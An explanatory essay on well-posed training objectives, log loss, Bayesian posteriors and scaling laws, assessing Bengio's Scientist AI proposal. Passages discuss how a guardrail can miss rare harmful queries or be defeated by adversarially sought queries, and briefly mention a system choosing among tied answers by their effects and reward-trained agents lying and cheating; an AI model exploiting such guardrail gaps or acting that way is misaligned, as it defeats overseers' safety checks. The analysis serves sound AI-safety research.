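# Whether well-posed training objectives yield better models as compute grows

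## What is a well-posed training objective?

A training objective is the quantity that a training procedure is designed to minimize or maximize. The procedure trains a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A language model, for example, takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. Researchers call the objective a loss when lower values are better. Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the weights, each of which lowers the loss a little. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic involved, and a developer can use more of it by enlarging the model, making more corrections, or having the model calculate for longer when it answers a question.

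Some training objectives have exactly one best solution and others have many. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has based a proposal for safer AI on this difference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how probable statements are and would not act on the world. The paper argues that more compute makes this system more accurate and more trustworthy because its objective has a single solution. Whether that follows depends on three separate questions: whether the best solution is unique, whether training gets near it, and whether it is what anyone wanted. Uniqueness is the easiest of these to study because it is a mathematical question.

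### Hadamard's conditions

Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in mathematical physics in 1902. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives his three conditions: a solution exists for any data, there is only one, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

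Training objectives can fail in all three ways. Existence fails when every candidate can be improved on. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a forecasting contest held that year in which entrants supplied probability densities over the whole number line. The values to predict were discrete, so entrants could raise their scores by concentrating density in thin spikes on those values. A thinner spike always scores higher, so there is no best forecast. Uniqueness fails when different predictions tie. For example, if a model's score depends only on whether its most probable answer came true, giving that answer a probability of 51% earns the same score as giving it 99%.

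The lecture notes illustrate instability with differentiation, which here means recovering a slope from a measured curve. Adding a ripple only 0.01 high that repeats 100 times between 0 and 1 changes the slope by up to 6.3, although the two curves look nearly identical. Similarly, under an unstable objective, a tiny change in the training data would produce a large change in the best predictions.

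Optimisation needs one more kind of stability, because training almost never reaches the exact best solution. Chen, Hoang and Long (2023), in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems*, recount that Tykhonov extended Hadamard's idea to minimisation in the early 1960s. His definition requires a unique minimiser, and it requires any sequence of candidates whose scores approach the minimum to approach that minimiser. The first condition does not guarantee the second. The function x²/(1 + x⁴) has its only minimum at x = 0, where it equals zero, but its value also approaches zero as x grows, and is about 0.0001 at x = 100. A search can therefore reach a nearly optimal score while far from the minimiser. Chen and colleagues prove an equivalent test for a broad class of functions, which is that the set of candidates scoring within a small margin of the minimum must shrink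 to zero width as the margin shrinks to zero.

A training objective is well-posed if it has exactly one best solution, and any model whose score approaches the best score also approaches that solution. This definition is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how sensitive the solution is to errors in the data. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (Li, 2026) points out that a system of equations can have exactly one solution and still magnify small errors enormously, and it treats such systems as ill-posed in practice.

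### Log loss and the true distribution

For models that output probabilities, the usual objective is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats, and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6 nats. Minimising log loss on a dataset is equivalent to maximum likelihood training, which picks the predictions that make the observed data most probable.

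Suppose that outcomes y really occur with probabilities p(y) and that the model predicts q(y). Its expected log loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y).

Adding and subtracting Σ p(y) log p(y) splits this into two parts:

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures how inherently unpredictable the outcomes are. It does not depend on q, so no model can reduce it. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with q when p is true.

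The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) and averaging over p gives −KL(p‖q) ≤ 0, with equality only when q and p are equal. Expected log loss therefore never falls below the entropy of p, and it reaches that bound only when q is the true distribution p. Strimmer Lab's *Maximum entropy* lists this bound as Gibbs' inequality.

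Tykhonov's extra condition holds too. For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and predicted probability q, the KL divergence is at least 2(p − q)², by Pinsker's inequality. A model whose loss is within 0.01 nats of the minimum therefore predicts a probability within about 0.07 of the true one. The guarantee is weaker for a model that makes predictions in many different contexts, because the loss is an average over them. An error of 5 nats on a context that appears once in a million adds only 0.000005 nats to the average, and a context that never appears adds nothing, so the optimum is undefined there.

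Log loss belongs to a larger family. Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution she actually believes, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. (They treat scores as rewards to maximise; *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work has switched to the opposite sign.) They also prove that, under mild conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of that forecast. Four rules, applied to an event with a true probability of 0.6, show what can happen:

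| Scoring rule | Reward to the forecaster | Best forecast | Unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log of the probability given to the outcome | 0.6 | yes |
| Quadratic (Brier) | minus the squared error | 0.6 | yes |
| Zero-one | 1 if the outcome judged more probable occurs | anything above 0.5 | no |
| Linear | the probability given to the outcome | 1 | yes |

For an event that happens 60% of the time, the linear rule gives a forecast of q an expected score of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the rule has a unique optimum, but that optimum is false. A well-posed objective can therefore lead a model to be certain of something that happens only 60% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery reject the linear rule "despite its intuitive appeal". A unique optimum is guaranteed to be the true probability only if the rule is strictly proper.

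### One prediction, many weight settings

All of this concerns predictions. The weights that produce them are never unique in an ordinary neural network, for reasons surveyed in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). The simplest is that swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). In networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged. Any positive factor works in place of two, so there are infinitely many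 equivalent settings. Zhao and colleagues find similar freedom in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Log loss is therefore well-posed as a function of the predictions but not of the weights. Its ill-posedness in the weights does not affect what the model will answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which formalizes the Scientist AI proposal, defines its objective on the whole predictor, meaning the complete assignment of probabilities to queries, and not on the weights.

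Ties are more serious when the tied solutions make different predictions. A training procedure may still look stable because some built-in preference makes it return the same solution every time. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (2026) warns that this stability comes from the selection rule, and that the objective's set of best solutions may still be unstable.

### The posterior

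The proof that log loss singles out the true distribution uses p, and no training run has access to p. It has a finite dataset. Bayesian statistics starts from that situation. It begins with a set of hypotheses about how the data arose and a prior, the probabilities given to those hypotheses before the data are seen. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data are taken into account:

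P(h | D) = P(D | h) P(h) / P(D).

Here P(D | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the dataset D if hypothesis h were true. The posterior predictive is the average of all the hypotheses' answers to a question, each weighted by the hypothesis's posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) favour a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight and can match it only by fitting the data better.

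The paper argues for averaging over theories as a way to avoid overconfidence. If two theories explain the data equally well but only one implies that a planned action is harmful, maximum likelihood scores them equally. Training can then put all the probability on either one, and if it settles on the theory that doesn't imply harm, the model will confidently predict "no harm". If the two theories also have equal priors and no others matter, the posterior gives each a weight of one half, and the predicted probability of harm is the average of their two predictions. In Hadamard's terms, the tie between theories is a failure of uniqueness, which the posterior removes because Bayes' rule determines the weights.

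A posterior exists only if P(D), which Bayes' rule divides by, is not zero. A dataset that recorded as plain facts both that the Earth is flat and that it is round would have zero probability under any coherent prior, so it would have no posterior. This helps explain a step that the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues calls contextualization. Most text enters the dataset in the form "this source asserted X", and sources can contradict each other without making the record of their assertions contradictory. If the data have positive probability, the posterior is unique. The paper then requires a training objective that equals zero at the posterior and is positive everywhere else, and it requires every sequence of predictors that drives the objective to its minimum to converge to the posterior on each query. These requirements match Tykhonov's definition almost word for word. However, they are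 a specification that a future system has to meet, and they don't make all queries converge at a common speed, so some answers may still be far off at any given stage.

A posterior can exist and be unique but still give poor predictions. One way to judge it is by its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Claims given a 70% probability, for example, should come true 70% of the time. But calibration alone is a weak standard. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless. Gneiting and Raftery therefore pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts.

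A deeper fault is misspecification, where none of the hypotheses considered is true. Li classifies this as non-existence because no setting of the model reproduces the data. For a loss-minimising system, that classification alone would be misleading.

A training objective can look well-posed even when it is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses is correct. With log loss, there is usually still a best-scoring hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the definition of the objective doesn't reveal that this answer is wrong. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues rules out misspecification by assuming that the hypotheses include at least one correct causal model, on the ground that language, mathematics and computer code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. Smaller systems cannot cover such a broad set of hypotheses. *Support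 Vector Machines with Applications* describes restricting the set of candidate functions as a common remedy for ill-posed learning problems, but every restriction raises the risk of excluding the truth.

### Two different optima

The word "optimum" now covers two distributions, and the debate about compute often runs them together.

The true distribution minimises expected log loss over everything the world might produce. Training can reach it only with unlimited data, and only if the hypotheses include it. For ordinary training, *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) similarly distinguishes the minimiser of the expected loss from the minimiser of the average loss on the available data.

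The other is the posterior on a fixed dataset. The prior and the data determine it before training begins, just as two large numbers determine their product before anyone multiplies them. Its value may be unknown, but finding it requires only calculation, with no further observations.

Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 paper that with more compute the method "converges to the correct prediction", by which they mean the posterior prediction. On that reading, the claim that compute, not data, is the only limit makes sense, but it would be false if the correct prediction meant the one given by the true distribution. Bengio and colleagues are more explicit in the 2026 paper, where they write that the posterior "can be mistaken under misspecification, insufficient data, or a bad prior" and leave open whether a finite dataset holds enough information to recognise the hazards that matter.

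### A coin thrown ten times

A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, though nobody predicting it knows this. Ten throws give 7 heads and 3 tails.

The maximum likelihood estimate is the q that minimises −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q), which is 0.7. It fits these ten throws better than the true value, 0.6, does: its average loss is 0.611 nats, compared with 0.632 for the true value.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior treats every bias f between 0 and 1 as equally probable beforehand. The posterior density is then proportional to f⁷(1 − f)³, and its average is the predicted probability of heads on the next throw. Yudkowsky and Cotton-Barratt, in *Laplace's Rule of succession*, prove the general formula: after M heads and N tails the prediction is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Here that makes 8/12, or about 0.667. On future throws of the coin, the predictions compare as follows:

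| Prediction for heads | Expected log loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true distribution) | 0.673 | 0 |
| 8/12 (posterior predictive) | 0.683 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 (maximum likelihood) | 0.696 | 0.023 |

The Bayesian prediction does better here, but not always. If the ten throws had given 6 heads, the maximum likelihood estimate would have been exactly right at 0.6, and the Bayesian estimate would have been 7/12, about 0.583. The prior helps most when data are scarce. After a single throw that lands heads, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of heads is 1, so the first tail brings an infinite loss. With the uniform prior, the estimate is 2/3.

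A neural network can learn the Bayesian answer from simulated throws. A programmer repeatedly draws a bias at random from the uniform prior, simulates eleven throws, and trains the network with log loss to predict the eleventh from the first ten. When the first ten include 7 heads, the eleventh lands heads in 8/12 of cases, so 8/12 is the unique optimum for that input. Simulation requires only compute, and with enough simulated throws a sufficiently flexible, well-trained network gets arbitrarily close to 8/12. It does not move on to 0.6, the real coin's probability of heads, because the simulations contain no information about that coin. Observing 600 heads in 1,000 real throws, however, would move the Bayesian prediction to 601/1002, or 0.5998.

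The prediction of 8/12 is off for this coin, but it is calibrated across a population of coins whose biases follow the uniform prior. A bad set of hypotheses causes a more lasting error. If the prior had allowed only biases of 0.5 or less, more throws would have moved the prediction towards 0.5, and neither more throws nor more compute could have reduced the excess loss below 0.020 nats.

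## Why would more compute bring a model closer to the right answers?

In the coin example, a network learned the Bayesian answer from simulated throws. Because a programmer can always simulate more throws, only compute limited how close the network could get. Bengio has argued since 2024 that the same approach can work for questions about the world in general, including whether an action would cause a catastrophe. He first proposed this as a research goal. Later papers added a way to generate the training data and then formal definitions, which make it easier to see which step is still an assumption.

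### A bound on harm that tightens with compute

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), asked whether enough computing power could help researchers design a provably safe AI. He proposed that an AI should consider many hypotheses about the world and reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will do major harm. In symbols, the AI rejects action a in context c if it finds a hypothesis h for which

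P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The left side is the probability, given the data D, that h is true and the action causes harm. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 20% gives the action a 90% chance of causing harm. The joint probability is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This exceeds a threshold of 0.01, so the AI would not act, even if every other hypothesis implied that the action was harmless.

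No computer could check every hypothesis, so Bengio proposed training a neural network to estimate these probabilities. A larger network trained for longer would estimate them better, even without new observations. He wanted a safety guarantee that converges to an exact upper bound on risk as compute grows.

If such a network treats a bad hypothesis as plausible, the AI is merely too cautious. If it gets the probability of a good hypothesis slightly wrong, more training can correct the error. Bengio thought the serious danger was a missing mode, a hypothesis that is probable under the exact posterior but to which the network assigns almost no probability. If the network assigned only 0.1% probability to the 20% hypothesis described above, the joint probability would be 0.0009, and the AI would go ahead.

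Missing modes are also hard to detect. A natural check is to draw hypotheses from the network and compare them with the data, but if the network gives a hypothesis a probability of one in a billion, a million draws have only a 0.1% chance of including it. Bengio suggested also drawing from a second, more exploratory generator. He also suggested including every theory in the scientific literature among the candidates, so that the AI would miss only theories that humans had missed too. He wrote that more compute could drive the training errors to zero "in principle".

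### Training data from a world model

Bengio and colleagues turned this goal into a design, the Scientist AI, in their 2025 paper. Its world model would propose theories that explain the observed data, in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

Describing how something works is often much easier than answering questions about it, and the design relies on this difference. For example, it is easy to estimate the chance that grass is wet after rain, but finding the chance that it rained, given that the grass is wet, means weighing every other way the grass could have become wet, such as snow or a sprinkler. Each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of combinations, so 30 unknowns produce more than a billion. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so the inference machine is a neural network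 that learns to approximate the answers. In this approach, called amortized inference, a single training run takes a lot of compute, but the network can then answer each query quickly.

The world model supplies the training data. The authors compare this with the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page of code although no computer can work out perfect play. They say that the program AlphaGo became better than any human because it could learn from games generated with those rules, as well as from records of expert games. The inference machine could likewise train on as many simulated situations as its developers had the computing power to generate. The authors write that scaling is "only limited by computation, not by data", whereas a network that imitates human text is ultimately limited by the amount of text available.

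That is true of the inference machine but not of the whole system. The world model has to learn from real observations, and a bad one will generate unlimited bad training data. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because its programmers knew the rules of Go exactly, but the paper acknowledges that the general approach has been less successful where a system must learn its world model. It predicts that the data requirement will be modest, because good theories tend to be short. The laws of physics, for example, take very few bits to state, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments could in principle identify them, though the system would still need some real data.

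The two parts also affect each other's errors. The world model depends on how well each theory explains the data, and in practice it may rely on the inference machine to estimate this. An inference machine with too little compute will underestimate the fit of any theory whose predictions are hard to work out. For example, quantum physics loses out to the approximations of chemistry when molecules get large, because the approximations take less compute. A shortage of compute therefore shifts the posterior towards theories that are easy to calculate with, as well as adding random noise. A hazard that appears only under a theory that takes a lot of compute may then get too little weight.

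### Why uniqueness matters for safety

Bengio and colleagues want the training objective to have a unique optimum for the sake of safety as well as accuracy. If several answers to a query scored equally well, a system could choose among them according to their effects on the world without losing accuracy, but it can't do this when only one answer is best. They contrast this with reward training, in which a larger model that trains for longer gets better at finding actions that achieve its goals, as Bengio argued in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026).

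Even with a well-defined posterior, some queries have no unique answer. A query that supposes something impossible, such as how likely rain is if 7 is an even number, requires dividing by zero, as a contradictory dataset does, so every answer is equally good. Bengio and colleagues propose using a guardrail, a check that can block a query or an output, to detect and reject such queries.

This protection is complete only at the optimum. Many different predictors have a loss slightly above the minimum, and the paper states that a trained network "will not be a global optimum". How much freedom remains depends on the size of the errors and which queries they affect.

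### Computational uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues call this remaining error computational uncertainty, because more computation could remove it without new data. For example, about 0.9% of odd 100-digit numbers are prime, so a predictor with no time to test a particular one could reasonably give it a 0.9% chance of being prime. A standard test on an ordinary computer would show almost at once whether the number is prime.

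The prior and the data determine the posterior, so the statement "the posterior probability that this action causes harm is below 1%" is either true or false, even though the harm itself remains uncertain. Bengio and colleagues use this in their 2026 paper to let the predictor answer questions about its own target, the posterior. If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 0.7, its uncertainty comes only from a lack of computation.

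A guardrail can allow for such errors with a safety margin. If developers know that the network's estimates are within 0.4 percentage points of the posterior, and they want to keep the posterior probability of harm below 1%, they should accept only estimates below 0.6%. But the size of the error is hard to know. The 2025 paper suggests standard statistical methods for cases where the network has found roughly the right theories but has some details wrong. These methods help much less with missing modes. The paper compares the search for theories to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accepts that there is "never any guarantee" of success without visiting every spot. The 2026 paper leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work.

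### The formal version

In the 2026 paper, Q(y | x) is the predictor's probability for statement y in context x, and Pₙ(y | x) is the exact posterior probability after n observations. Requirement 3.34 applies the definition of a well-posed objective to this posterior. The training objective J must satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q.

Driving J to zero must also bring every answer to its posterior value. The paper leaves the exact form of J open, but an average KL divergence would meet the requirement. Give each query a positive weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let J be the weighted average of the divergences between Pₙ and Q. The contribution of a single query can't exceed the total, so w × KL ≤ J. Pinsker's inequality then gives

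|Pₙ(y | x) − Q(y | x)| ≤ √(J / 2w).

As J goes to zero, the error on every query does too, although the guarantee is weaker for queries with little weight.

Requirement 3.34 doesn't imply that training will bring J to zero. The paper addresses this with Assumption 4.13, under which a margin δₜ and the share of queries in use with an error larger than δₜ both shrink to zero as the number of training steps t grows.

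The paper then shows that confident mistakes become rare. It defines a failure of "epistemic caution" as occurring when the predictor Q is confident and the posterior Pₙ is not. For a chosen level ρ, this means either Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the predictor fails if it gives a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or a probability below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1.

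By Proposition 4.14, the share of queries with such failures goes to zero. The proof uses the fact that Q and Pₙ differ by more than ρ/2 in every failure, which is 0.05 in the example. By Assumption 4.13, the margin δₜ eventually drops below 0.05. From then on, every failure is among the queries whose error is larger than δₜ, and the share of those queries goes to zero.

The proof is valid, but it adds little to its assumption. The proposition applies the assumed convergence to one kind of error, and it doesn't specify how much compute is needed to make such errors rarer than any particular level. The paper notes that overconfident answers to rare queries may remain after any finite amount of training.

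### Does a unique optimum mean that training will find it?

If training drove J to zero, Assumption 4.13 would follow from Requirement 3.34, because a predictor that converges on every query also converges on all but a vanishing share of them. But the argument lacks a reason to expect J to reach zero. In the proof of a related result, Proposition 4.16, Bengio and colleagues infer directly from the uniqueness of the optimum that Q approaches Pₙ with enough computation, but uniqueness alone does not justify this step.

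A tiny network shows why. Suppose that the posterior probability of some event is 0.9 and that the network has a single weight w. It predicts

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), where r = max(0, w).

The unique best prediction is 0.9, which the network makes when w is about 2.2. But if training starts at w = −1, r is 0 and the prediction is 0.5. Small changes to w don't change this prediction, so they can't lower the loss, and training leaves w at −1. After a billion more steps, the loss would still be 0.37 nats above its minimum.

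A larger network would probably avoid this trap. If r is the sum of ten such terms, and each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance that all ten start negative is 1 in 1,024. If at least one starts positive, training can adjust it until the prediction is right. This is a reason for optimism about large networks, but it depends on how networks behave in training and doesn't follow from the optimum being unique.

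Large networks also can't train on every query. Even if queries have a maximum length, their number grows exponentially with that length, so the network must generalise from the queries it has trained on to the rest. The paper says its framework turns the usual problem of generalising from training to deployment into one of optimisation. This is correct about the target, but a network that has trained on a small fraction of the queries still has to guess the answers to the others, and its average loss on the queries it has trained on may not show how well it does so.

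The authors describe their accuracy claims as asymptotic, meaning they concern the limit of unlimited data and computation. They leave corrections for finite data and compute outside the paper's scope, and acknowledge that the predictor's error rate may sometimes rise before that limit is reached. They were less cautious in their 2025 paper, where they wrote of larger networks that "we will always get improvements in performance".

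### A rare query with a large error

As with log loss, a small average can hide a large error on a rare query. Suppose that J is an average KL divergence and that one query has a weight of one in a million. The query asks whether a certain action would cause serious harm. The posterior probability is 0.5, but the network predicts 0.001. The divergence on this query is

0.5 log(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 log(0.5 / 0.999) = 2.76 nats.

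After weighting, the dangerous error adds less than 0.000003 nats to J, about as much as predicting 50.12% instead of 50% on every query. Training to lower the average loss therefore favors fixing the dangerous error no more than fixing a trivial one spread over all queries. Yet a guardrail that blocks actions with an estimated probability of harm above 1% would let this action through, although the probability under the exact posterior is 50%.

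The inequality above also gives the value of J that would rule out an error larger than 0.1 on a given query:

| Weight of the query | Amount the error adds to J (nats) | J needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.028 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00028 | 0.000002 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0000028 | 0.00000002 |

A network might do much better than these guarantees, because what it learns from common queries can carry over to rare ones. The average loss alone can't show whether this has happened.

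The paper requires training to give a non-negligible share of the weight to safety-relevant queries. This helps, but the queries split that share. If 100,000 of them split 10% of the weight equally, each has a weight of one in a million. A guardrail that checked a billion actions a day would still face a one-in-a-million query about a thousand times a day. It could face such a query much more often if someone searched for queries on which it fails, and the paper excludes these adversarial queries from its analysis.

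### When is the exact posterior a good enough guardrail?

Appendix A of the paper gives the simplest version of the safety argument. In it, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount α or more. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

The quantity a(Q) measures what happens over the whole period of use. It is the increase in the log-odds of the harm when people use the predictor Q behind its guardrail, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The designers choose a maximum acceptable increase, A_safe. The result is that

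a(Qₜ) → a(Pₙ) ≤ A_safe as training continues.

The arrow depends on the convergence in Assumption 4.13. That convergence may not be enough, because the guardrail has a sharp threshold. If the true increase for some answer is exactly α, the ideal guardrail withholds that answer, but a network whose estimate is slightly too low will release it, however small the error. A safety margin would solve this.

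The inequality is a second premise, that a guardrail using the exact posterior would be adequate. This can fail even though the guardrail checks every answer, because small increases can add up. Suppose that α is 0.02 and that the system releases 1,000 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the harm by 0.01. The guardrail passes all of them. If their effects add, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A harm that had a chance of one in a million would then have a chance of about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume the premise for each harm and each way of deploying the system. More compute doesn't help to satisfy the premise, which already assumes that the guardrail has the exact posterior. The premise also doesn't address whether the posterior itself reflects the hazard.

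### Exclusions and evidence so far

The 2026 paper does not cover deliberate misuse, the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, interactions between several predictors, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. The error on the rare query above is one such mistake. The paper's main safety theorem covers unfinished training, but only for harms that require many coordinated errors. For isolated errors, the authors recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large, which again requires estimating how far the network is from the posterior.

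Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. LawZero's statement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), released with the paper in July, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The team proposed experiments to test those assumptions but reported no results. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components of the system at scale.

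As of late November 2026, LawZero's list of research included no trained Scientist AI and no measurement of how closely a predictor approaches the posterior as compute grows. The only experiments listed tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen language models could detect changes researchers had made to their internal activity. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published on November 10.

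## How far does the loss fall as compute grows, and what stops it?

Researchers have trained many hundreds of ordinary language models with log loss and recorded how the loss changed with network size, amount of text and length of training. They tested these models on new text, where the ideal is the true distribution, whereas the Scientist AI's target is a posterior. The measurements still show how quickly compute removes error and which errors remain when the data run out.

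### Three sources of error

A model's excess loss is the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value, the entropy of the true distribution. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split this excess into three parts by comparing four predictors:

- f\* is the best predictor of all, which for log loss is the true distribution.
- f_F is the best predictor that a network of the chosen size can represent.
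- f_n is the predictor of that size with the lowest loss on the n training examples.
- f̃ is the predictor that training actually produces.

If L(f) is the expected loss of predictor f on new data, then

L(f̃) − L(f\*) = [L(f_F) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_n) − L(f_F)] + [L(f̃) − L(f_n)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the network being too small. The second is the estimation error, which comes from training on a finite set of examples that represents the world imperfectly. The last is the optimisation error, which comes from training that stopped early or reached a poor solution. If the four predictors had losses of 1.80, 1.85, 2.00 and 2.03 nats, the three errors would be 0.05, 0.15 and 0.03, for an excess loss of 0.23.

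| Error | What reduces it | Can compute reduce it when the data are fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | a larger network | yes |
| Estimation | more examples | not by enlarging the network or training for longer, though a different training method may help |
| Optimisation | more training steps, or a better optimiser | usually, unless training is stuck |

Bottou and Bousquet call a learning problem small-scale if the number of examples limits it, and large-scale if computing time does. By this definition, a training run on trillions of words is small-scale if the developer has compute to spare but no more text. The developer can then make the optimisation error negligible, which leaves the approximation error and the estimation error. Enlarging the network lowers the approximation error, because a larger network can represent more functions. In the classical theory, it also raises the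 estimation error, because more of those functions fit the examples by accident.

Estimation error is easiest to see in a problem that needs no network. Suppose that a process has V possible outcomes and a forecaster uses their frequencies in D independent draws as the predicted probabilities. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) derives an expected excess loss of about (V − 1)/(2D) nats for large D. With 1,001 outcomes and 100,000 draws, that is 0.005 nats. (The approximation assumes that every outcome has turned up, since the forecaster would give an unseen outcome a probability of zero.) A faster computer would calculate the same frequencies sooner but wouldn't reduce the excess loss. Doubling the number of draws would halve it.

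### The scaling law and its constants

For language models, researchers estimate these errors by fitting formulas called scaling laws to the measured losses of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When data were plentiful, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The gains shrank when they enlarged only the network or only the dataset. They estimated that a network eight times as large needs roughly five times as much data to avoid a penalty from having too little. Under their formulas, the loss would fall to zero with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Text is not that predictable, and they noted that the curve must eventually flatten.

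Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E stands for the entropy of text, which no model can reduce. The term A/N^α is the approximation error, because it shrinks only when the network grows. The term B/D^β combines the estimation and optimisation errors. The formula can't separate them because these models saw each token once, so a larger dataset also meant more training steps.

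The formula is named after Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed the team's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained on less text with the same compute.

The constants published in 2022 were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and refitted the formula to 240 of them:

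| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The cause was that the optimiser searching for the best constants had stopped before it reached them, as the original team confirmed. The same fault made the error bars too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

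The exponents imply slow returns. With β = 0.3658, doubling the data removes 22% of the data term, whereas in the frequency-counting problem it removes half.

### An unlimited network on a fixed dataset

Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla's did, goes through them once, and spends all further compute on a larger network. The refitted formula gives these losses:

| Parameters | Approximation term (nats) | Data term (nats) | Predicted loss (nats per token) |
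|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.182 | 0.075 | 2.074 |
| 70 billion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 1.929 |
| 7 trillion | 0.016 | 0.075 | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.075 | 1.892 |

A network of unlimited size trained on the same text would have about half the excess loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. Its loss would still be 0.075 nats above the floor, so it would give the actual next token about 7% less probability, in geometric mean, than the ideal predictor does. Halving that remaining excess would take 6.7 times as much text. With only 100 billion tokens, the remaining excess would be 0.197 nats.

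These figures are rough. The original constants give a remainder of 0.142 nats instead of 0.075, although both fits describe the same experiments. The floor E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, which is large compared with 0.075. The runs behind the formula also stopped at 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, cautions that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

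Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of these had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Growing the network while the dataset stays fixed also pushes the number of tokens per parameter down into this range, so the formula fits worst in the limit that matters here.

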